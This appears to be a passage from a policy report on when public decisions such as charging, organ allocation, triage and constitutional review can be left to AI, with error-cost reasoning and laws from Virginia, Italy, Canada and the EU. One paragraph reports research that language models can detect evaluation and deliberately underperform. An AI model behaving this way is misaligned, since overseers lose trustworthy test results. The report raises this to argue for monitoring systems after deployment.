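A single error rate weights all errors equally. Suppose an AI system working alone misses emergencies in 1 percent of cases and raises false alarms in 3 percent. With a nurse's review, it misses emergencies in 2 percent and raises false alarms in 1 percent. Review lowers the total error rate from 4 percent to 3, but if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 19, it raises the harm per 100 patients from 22 units to 39. Calculating the loss from each kind of error separately and then adding the losses together accounts for this difference.

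The error rates may also be unknown. A system that makes no mistakes in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of 1 percent, since a system with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of passing. Lonkar proves more generally that a test without errors never shows that the risk is zero. When the consequences are grave, an office will want to rule out even rare errors, which requires more testing. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. British surgeons would need 34 years to transplant that many livers from deceased donors at the 2024/25 rate.

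A reviewer who sees one case at a time may accept each result without noticing an error that many cases share, as with the liver score's treatment of cancer patients. Two safeguards may also fail together, for example if the reviewer relies on the same faulty record as the software. *R-BED* requires testers to assume that this can happen until they have tried the system with both safeguards weakened at once.

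Small losses can also add up to serious harm. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, each with a possible loss of 100, and its AI gets 4 percent wrong. Reviewing every case would prevent 10,000 of the 40,000 errors, saving 1 million, but would cost 20 million. If losses simply add together, the formula gives the right answer, which is not to review every case. It gives the wrong answer if the errors repeatedly affect the same people or neighbourhood, because a family that loses 100 ten times may lose its home. Reviewing a random sample of 5,000 cases would cost only 100,000 and could reveal such a pattern. The agency would then have to correct the system, because overturning only the sampled errors would help very few of the people affected.

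Finally, Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that frontier language models can, at least in controlled settings, detect when they are being evaluated and deliberately underperform or otherwise adapt their behaviour. A system's error rate in a test may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in use. This is a reason to keep measuring errors after the system goes live, using ordinary cases that look no different from the rest, and to doubt a reviewer who relies on the test result and stops checking.

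### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An office can let the AI settle easy cases and pass doubtful ones to a person, which researchers call deferral. For each case, the system multiplies its estimated chance of being wrong by the loss the error would cause. If this expected loss is greater than the expected loss from involving a reviewer, including the reviewer's own likely errors, the case goes to the reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should take those where review is expected to reduce the loss most, so each further case adds less than the one before.

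The gain can be large. Suppose that of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example, 900 are easy and 100 are hard.

| | Errors in easy cases | Errors in hard cases | All errors | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9 | 31 | 40 | 0 |
| Review of every case | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20,000 |
| Review of hard cases only | 9 | 10 | 19 | 2,000 |

Reviewing only the hard cases costs a tenth as much as reviewing everything and leaves fewer errors, because the reviewer no longer changes correct answers to wrong ones in easy cases. Higher stakes may strengthen the argument for combining AI with selective human review. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compared such a combination with using humans alone. Cutting the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion from 5 percent to 0.01 percent nearly tripled the cost of the combined method, but its saving over humans alone grew from 35 to 39 percent.

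All this depends on the system correctly identifying doubtful cases, which the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test did not do. The proof in the deferral paper assumes that the system's estimates of its own errors are accurate, but a new disease or a change in policing can suddenly make them inaccurate.

A simulation of errors in American food assistance payments shows why people should also review cases that AI doesn't flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), reviewers either checked only flagged cases or also did ordinary review of other cases. If they corrected 60 percent of the real errors among the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions could meet the payment error target by checking flagged cases alone, and 24 could by combining the two methods. If they corrected all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Even perfect reviewers who checked only flagged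 cases couldn't correct the types of error that the AI was unable to detect.

Disagreement about values is also different from doubt about the answer, and it can remain even when a model is certain of its prediction. Tomašev and colleagues list subjectivity, meaning how far success depends on preference rather than fact, as a separate property of a task, and expect highly subjective tasks to need a human to specify the values. An office could require particular kinds of conflict to go to a person, however confident the model is. It would have to identify those conflicts in advance, because the models in the kidney experiments were poor at predicting when people would hesitate.

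### What levels of automation can predict

The older theory of automation gave less weight to consequences. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers decide how far to automate each step mainly by its effects on the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people involved, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the harm a bad outcome would cause. This order has some merit because starting from human performance makes designers ask whether the human will still be paying attention. A designer who starts from the stakes may simply add a human without asking this.

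But a level of automation on paper may be a poor guide to what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and often fail to predict what happens there. They want research to move from artificial tasks to real working environments. The same caution applies to the five-rung ladder.

*R-BED* sets a stricter test. It holds that "human involvement is not itself a control", so it counts a human reviewer as a safeguard only after testers have planted errors at a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewer catches. They also measure how often the reviewer intervenes wrongly. *R-BED* requires independent measurement if the consequences are serious, and it gives no credit to a reviewer who cannot block or reverse the action. In effect, the test measures *h* before anyone relies on it. Few public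 offices have done this, and a small hospital or a rural prosecutor may not have enough cases to do it alone.

### A framework for criminal justice

*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), published by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, turns these ideas into a procedure for police, courts and prisons. The task force that wrote it included judges, police executives, technologists and formerly incarcerated people. Under the procedure, an agency first defines its problem and explains why AI would solve it better than the alternatives.

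The agency then screens the system for six dangers, including making decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review and impairing a person's right to contest a decision. If the agency finds a danger it cannot remove, it should not use the system.

Systems that pass are rated low or substantial on both risk and opportunity. Any tool that influences charging, bail, sentencing or similar decisions is likely to count as substantial risk. The task force deliberately made this category wide, so on a scale from 1 to 10 it might begin at 4. The opportunity rating depends on how strong the evidence of improvement is, whether the people affected support the tool, and whether it is worth the money.

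| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Proceed with enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Proceed with basic safeguards | Study costs and benefits first |

The enhanced safeguards include independent validation, a formal comparison with approaches that don't use AI, and a way for people to challenge decisions that AI influenced. The framework doesn't recommend less AI just because the stakes are high. "A high-stakes context doesn't automatically mean AI increases risk", the task force writes, because the risk depends on whether the tool makes the existing process better or worse. A GPT-3.5 charging tool would be rated "generally avoid", given how the model handled the planted flaws. A newer model might get a better rating, but only with evidence from charging decisions.

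The ratings still depend on judgment. When the evidence conflicts with the affected community's views, the assessment team decides how to weigh them and records why. The task force also asks agencies to document the reason for every override but not for agreement. This safeguard could backfire because it gives staff the same incentive to agree as the chemical-accident software did. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would reduce the problem with little extra work.

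*Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces the three hypothetical uses to which the task force applied its framework in September 2026: tools that draft police reports, general-purpose AI in public defenders' offices, and software that classifies prisoners. The same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it. If a public defender's AI invents a precedent, the lawyer can look it up before filing, but an invented detail in a police report may become the evidence a prosecutor uses to decide whether to charge.

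Michigan planned to begin testing a new prisoner classification system in selected men's prisons on 1 December. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and whether he can join some training and education programmes. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state expects predictions of future violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but that its announcement does not explain how it calculated that figure. Without the current error rate and the error rate when staff review the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the tool is an improvement or what the reviewers would add. The state could design the pilot to measure both rates.

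### The Non-Delegable Core

The formula allows an AI system to replace a human whenever the system makes fewer or less harmful errors. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) rejects this for a class of decisions it calls the *Non-Delegable Core*. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment in a context that nobody can fully specify in advance. The paper argues that a human must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough, however capable the model is.

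Their argument is about authority and responsibility. They argue that a legitimate public decision must trace back through an unbroken chain of authorisation to a person whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They distinguish this from Weizenbaum's view that computers lack wisdom, and take no position on whether AI can judge as well as people. They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right. In the formula, the gap between *a* and *h* narrows or reverses as the AI gets better, so anyone who wants to keep a human in the decision needs a reason like theirs.

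Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that it is enough for humans to write the rules. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. The second is that one AI could check another. They reply that this lengthens the chain without ending it in a person. The third is that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this and agree that it improves what the system does, but argue that it still leaves no person answerable for the result.

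The reply about rules fits only one of the four criteria. It explains why a human must make moral judgments that depend on the details of a case, but not why a human must make every irreversible decision, since people can write good rules for some of those in advance. A surgeon can't take back a transplanted liver, for example, but a public body can decide beforehand how to rank the patients. The reply also doesn't explain why a human must make every coercive decision. A speeding fine is coercive, yet few people would call it illegitimate for a computer to issue one when a camera has recorded the speed and the driver can contest the fine before a person.

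If meeting any one criterion is enough, the core of decisions reserved for humans would include organ allocation and much of triage, as well as charging and constitutional review. A human would have to choose among hundreds of patients for each liver, and some patients would die because of the delay or the poorer match. Engin and colleagues accept that failing to use a capable system can also wrong the public, and they leave others to set the boundaries in particular fields. It would be more plausible to treat rights, coercion and irreversibility as reasons for close scrutiny, and to require a human to decide each case only when the values at stake depend on that case or when the state is condemning someone.

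Their main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated debt notices. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The example supports their claim about responsibility, but it can't show that a human is needed even when the system is accurate, because Robodebt was wrong on a huge scale and would have been unacceptable under the formula too.

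The paper's most useful addition is an aggregate version of the core. Decisions that each look unimportant can together do serious harm, as when a platform's choices about what to remove or promote gradually narrow public debate. Involving a human in each decision would not help, because nobody would see the overall pattern. Engin and colleagues therefore require an institution that monitors all the decisions together and has the power to correct them. A welfare agency or a transplant service needs such a body even if officials sign off on every case.

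### The four decisions compared

The table applies these tests to the four decisions. The last column uses the rungs of the ladder of control and, where it matters, separates setting a rule from deciding a case.

| Decision | Stakes | Time | Reversibility | Can anyone check errors? | Depth of value conflict | Degree of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Liberty, work and reputation; safety of victims | Days or weeks | Partial: a dropped charge does not restore lost time | Legal flaws, yes; choice among valid charges, mostly no | Deep, and often specific to the case | Human with advice |
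| Organ allocation | Life or death for several patients | Hours; 45 minutes to answer an offer | None after surgery | Partly: nobody sees how the other patient would have done | Deep, but people can settle most of it in a rule | Accountable humans set the rule; human approval of each offer |
| Emergency triage | Life or lasting injury, usually for one patient | Minutes | High until the patient deteriorates | Mostly, within hours or days | Shallow on an ordinary day, deep when ventilators run out | Human with advice; human veto when software raises urgency |
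| Constitutional review | The rights of everyone under the law | Months | Low: a later ruling or an amendment | No agreed standard for the outcome | Deepest, including how to read the text | Humans decide the outcome unaided; advice on search and summaries |

The degree of human control depends on more than the stakes. In the table, software has more power in triage than in constitutional review, even though a triage error can kill within the hour and some constitutional rulings concern a minor tax. Software can help more in triage because hospitals can measure its errors, nurses have little time, and on most days everyone agrees that the sickest patient should go first.

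Because a missed emergency in triage does more harm than a false alarm, software could move a patient up the queue at once, subject to a nurse's veto, but need a nurse's decision to move anyone down. If the nurse is too busy to respond, the likely error is then a false alarm. This works only if the software raises few patients, since triage is useless if everyone is marked urgent. If a trial showed that nurses' changes did more harm than good, a hospital could give the software more power on ordinary days.

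In organ allocation, most of the human effort should go into writing the formula and running a body that monitors who receives livers and who dies waiting. A surgeon's approval of each offer is still useful because the surgeon may know something about the patient that the score doesn't include.

Different parts of a charging decision call for different degrees of human control. Software can review a case file for signs of an unlawful search or mistaken identity, and a lawyer can check its findings. An office could reasonably require such software if it catches flaws that prosecutors miss. The choice between two valid charges can't be checked in the same way and depends on the evidence in the case, so the prosecutor should make it, preferably before seeing an AI recommendation.

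The formula does not apply to the outcome of constitutional review, because without an agreed standard of error neither *a* nor *h* has a value, and testing a better model could not supply one. The case for human judges therefore has to rest on authority and accountability. The formula does apply to the search for precedents, where a court can compare the number of relevant rulings missed by the software with the number missed by clerks.

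## Laws and rules that reserve decisions for humans

Several governments require a human to make, or at least oversee, some public decisions. Virginia and Italy name the decisions and assign them to an official. Canada requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. The European Union mostly regulates the software, and its data protection law also lets people object to automated decisions. A rule that requires only human involvement may still let software make the decision.

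### Decisions assigned to an official

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other official in charge to make each decision on pre-trial release, prosecution, trial, sentencing, probation, parole and supervision in prison. Nobody may make one "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools he considers often biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The law applies to any algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it covers a points formula like the Public Safety Assessment as well as an LLM.

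The law is less clear about what the official has to do. Under the version that first passed the House of Delegates, a tool's output "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision, according to the bill summary from VPAP (2025), a group that tracks Virginia politics. The final law has no such limit. A prosecutor who signs every charge that software proposes is involved in the decision and has formally made it. A court could read the law more strictly and require the official's own judgment. But the law doesn't require the office to keep the recommendation on file or tell the defendant about it, and it allows only challenges that other law already permits.

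Italy's Law 132, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), is more specific. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. Riva Crugnola (2026) calls this an explicit *riserva di umanità*, a reservation for humans. In Italy the term "magistrate" includes public prosecutors, so the rule seems to cover charging decisions too. Because the article lists the steps within a decision, a judge who let software assess the evidence and then signed the result would break the rule. Such a breach seems hard to detect, though, and Article 15 sets no penalty. It is also unclear whether the article covers the Constitutional Court, since many of its members are not career magistrates.

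For healthcare, Article 7 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. That wording fits a surgeon's decision to accept a liver better than it fits triage, where a nurse usually assigns the triage level. It may not cover ranking patients for organs, which is neither a diagnosis nor a choice of treatment. Patients also have a right to know that AI is in use. Under a similar right, Sarah Meredith might have learned that a score would determine her place in the queue, but not how heavily it weighted her age.

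In the rest of the public administration, AI may only support the official, who under Article 14 "remains solely responsible" for the decision. A person who loses a benefit then knows whom to hold to account. But the same rule could shield from blame the managers who bought the software and set the official's caseload, a problem Elish described as a moral crumple zone.

Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, questions how far the law can govern AI in criminal trials and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it. Until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect, the Ministry of Justice authorises the use of AI in ordinary courts, which gives the government some power over judges' tools. The EU has since postponed much of the Act.

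### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government ties the human's role to the expected impact of the decision. A department must complete an impact assessment before it starts using an automated system, and publish the result. The score places the project on one of four levels, based on factors such as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The table shows the main requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as they stood before amendments in June 2025.

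| Level | Expected impact | Human role | Outside review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None required | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Head of the department |
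| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The amendments kept the four levels and, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, aimed to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

A department cannot lower a project's level by promising safeguards, because safeguards do not change the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision. Virginia's law, by contrast, may require only a signature.

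At levels III and IV, the directive requires a human to make every final decision, so a department cannot let software settle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to an officer. The department must also keep the human even if testing shows that the human adds errors. These requirements would make sense if the aim were to make someone answerable for each decision, but the directive's stated aims are mostly to reduce risk and make decisions more accurate and consistent.

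The directive covers administrative decisions by federal institutions. Provinces run most Canadian hospitals, and courts are not government departments, so the directive is more useful as a model for the four decisions than as a rule in force.

### Duties on high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act allows *high-risk* systems if the companies that make them and the offices that use them meet certain requirements. It does not reserve any of the four decisions for humans outright. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law) states that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity", but recitals are not binding on their own.

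Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the binding rule on human control, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the office using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally does not require a human to decide each case, so the power to veto the system's outputs might be enough. It also does not require the office to show that its overseers catch errors.

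These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that under the EU's amendments to the Act that year, the rules for listed uses, such as those in courts and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* on the legal blog datalawgy. The 2030 deadline matters mainly for systems already in use when the rules take effect.

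The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify a system by its intended purpose, and its maker cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer. Tools that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt unless they profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

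In the courts, including constitutional courts, a tool is high-risk if it drafts judgments or analyses the facts of a case to pick relevant precedents, but an ordinary search engine is not. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out unanswered factual questions is exempt as long as it doesn't suggest answers. These rules sensibly encourage judges to decide first and use software to check their work afterwards.

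The list of high-risk uses explicitly includes emergency triage. The draft's example is software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. If triage software counts as a medical device, the rules for products, which take effect later, may apply instead.

Some uses of AI in charging decisions may fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The draft treats public prosecutors as law enforcement authorities, but the Act lists only five high-risk uses for them: predicting who will become a victim, lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, predicting offending, and profiling. An LLM that assessed a witness's credibility would be high-risk, but one that took the police's facts as given and proposed a charge does not clearly fit any of the five. It would still influence the charging decision more directly than some listed tools.

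Such a tool might still count as one that helps a judicial authority apply the law. According to the draft, that depends on what prosecutors use it for and how independent they are under national law. The EU's top court has held that some German prosecutors were not independent enough to issue European arrest warrants, because the executive could influence them. On the same reasoning, the same charging tool could be high-risk in Italy, where prosecutors are independent of the government, but not in Germany. This would be a strange result, because a suspect needs at least as much protection from a prosecutor who takes instructions from a minister as from an independent one.

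### Is organ allocation covered?

The British liver scheme is outside the EU, but other European countries also rank patients for organs. The most relevant entry in the Act covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, or to grant those services. In the Commission's draft this includes setting priorities, for example with software that distributes a limited number of home-care hours among elderly and dependent people. Software that distributes scarce livers seems to be the same kind of system with higher stakes, so an AI model that ranked patients for a public transplant service would probably be high-risk.

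The Act applies only to AI systems, so it might not cover a fixed formula. A footnote in the draft about websites that match voters with parties says that a static questionnaire with fixed scoring would not count as AI. The Transplant Benefit Score is harder to classify, because statisticians estimated its weights from past patients but the software that ranks people only applies them. If a similar formula fell outside the Act, a transplant service could avoid the Act's duties by keeping the formula instead of switching to an LLM. Yet most of the problems in Britain, including the five-year limit and the fault that affected cancer patients, occurred with a formula.

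The table summarises how the rules described so far apply to the four decisions.

| Decision | Virginia | Italy | EU AI Act, from December 2027 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Official must decide | Magistrate must decide | Depends on what the tool does and how independent the prosecutor is |
| Organ allocation | Not covered | Doctor decides on treatment; ranking unclear | Probably high-risk, unless it is a fixed formula |
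| Emergency triage | Not covered | Doctor decides on treatment; the nurse's role is unclear | High-risk |
| Constitutional review | Not covered | Unclear for the Constitutional Court | High-risk, except for search and clerical tools |

### A right to object

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", whether by AI or by a formula, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

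The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, because an office would only need somebody to sign the automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment made that harder by treating a credit score as the decision where lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a transplant ranking. A surgeon who accepts a liver for the patient at the top of the list never considers the patients below, so for them the ranking seems to be the decision. A transplant service in the EU would then probably need a law that authorises the ranking and protects those patients, including by letting them contest their place.

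A European court would be more likely to treat the bail score used in Dane County as advice, because the judge there often departed from it.

This test depends on how officials behave, which the person affected usually can't observe. OQ could rely on the German court's findings about lenders, but a suspect or patient would have to get similar evidence from the office that used the software. The test could also reward pointless overrides, since an office whose staff reject some recommendations at random looks more independent than one whose staff reject only the bad ones.

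In 2025, the EU amended its rules for settling consumer disputes out of court. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the parties must be told when automated means influence a decision in their dispute, and they can ask a human to review the outcome. A consumer doesn't have to prove that the software decided alone. Such a right could suit the ranking of transplant patients, as long as the review happens while the patient is still waiting.

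### Rules that courts set for themselves

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child should not have to pay certain fees for therapy, and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the idea of a reserved decision to the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found that the judge had not violated due process, because he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision. The Court also told the body that administers the country's courts to issue guidance on using generative AI.

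It is reasonable to ask whether a judge reached a decision before consulting a chatbot, since a judge who decides first can't be anchored by the chatbot's answer. But outsiders may have only the judge's account of the order. A draft saved before the judge opened the chatbot would be better evidence, and a court could require judges to keep one.

Italy's judicial council, the CSM, oversees the careers and discipline of judges and prosecutors. In October 2025 it adopted recommendations on using AI in the justice system, *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), based on legality, transparency, proportionality and the magistrate's freedom to decide. A 2026 document for court offices, published by the legal journal Giustizia Insieme, supports using AI for routine work but rules out letting it replace a magistrate's reasoning or assessment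 of evidence. It offered practical precautions for the period before the EU rules took effect, which were then expected by August 2026. Because those rules have been postponed, courts will need such precautions for well over a year longer.

Guidance of this kind is quick to write and revise, and judges know which tasks they are tempted to rely on a chatbot for. But judges are policing themselves, and a breach may be discovered only if the judge discloses it, as the judge in Cartagena did.

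### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are generally bad at the oversight these policies require.

Green's more serious claim is that the policies, besides failing to help, *legitimise* bad tools. An agency that wants to use a biased or unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the human official who makes the final decision. The tool then comes into use because of a safeguard that doesn't work, and the official takes the blame when the tool fails.

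*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how this can happen. The defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, whose owner keeps its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score does not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The judge's freedom to disregard the score thus helped justify using a score that the defendant couldn't examine. Experiments could test whether warnings make judges more careful, but the court did not make its approval depend on the results.

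Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, Virginia would ask a prosecutor's office how many planted errors its lawyers caught, as well as whether a lawyer signed.

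Of the rules described here, Canada's directive comes closest to his proposal, with its published assessments, outside experts and, at the highest level, approval by ministers. But the version from before June 2025 does not require evidence that human review works.

### What oversight rules still achieve

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules do more than catch errors. A rule that gives a decision to a named official also settles who must explain it and whom a court can overrule. Without such a rule, everyone involved can deny responsibility for the decision, as SCHUFA tried to do in OQ's case. An official who reviews files badly can still be questioned on appeal, and a pattern of bad reviews can be evidence against the office.

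Courts have sometimes enforced the requirement in a way that helped the people affected. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. It treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had made them. Uber is a private company, but a court could also examine what reviewers in a public office actually did.

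The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Amsterdam ruling helped the drivers because the court examined what the formal review involved in practice, while the court in *Loomis* accepted that the judge was free to disagree and did not ask how often judges do. A law could keep the named official and also require the office to log recommendations, measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and disclose the results to anyone who appeals. The official would remain accountable, and the office would be accountable for the conditions in which that official worked.

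Green's proposal also has drawbacks. A small prosecutor's office may not be able to produce the evidence, and approval for one model may mean little after the company updates it. A long approval process could delay a triage tool that would save lives, while nurses' unaided decisions would need no justification. Under a fairer version, the agency would compare the tool with its current practice and could run a limited trial to collect the evidence.

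People disagree about what counts as an error in constitutional cases, so evidence of this kind can't settle who should decide them. A legislature that wanted to reserve those decisions for judges would have to do so explicitly in law, as Italy's did for its magistrates.
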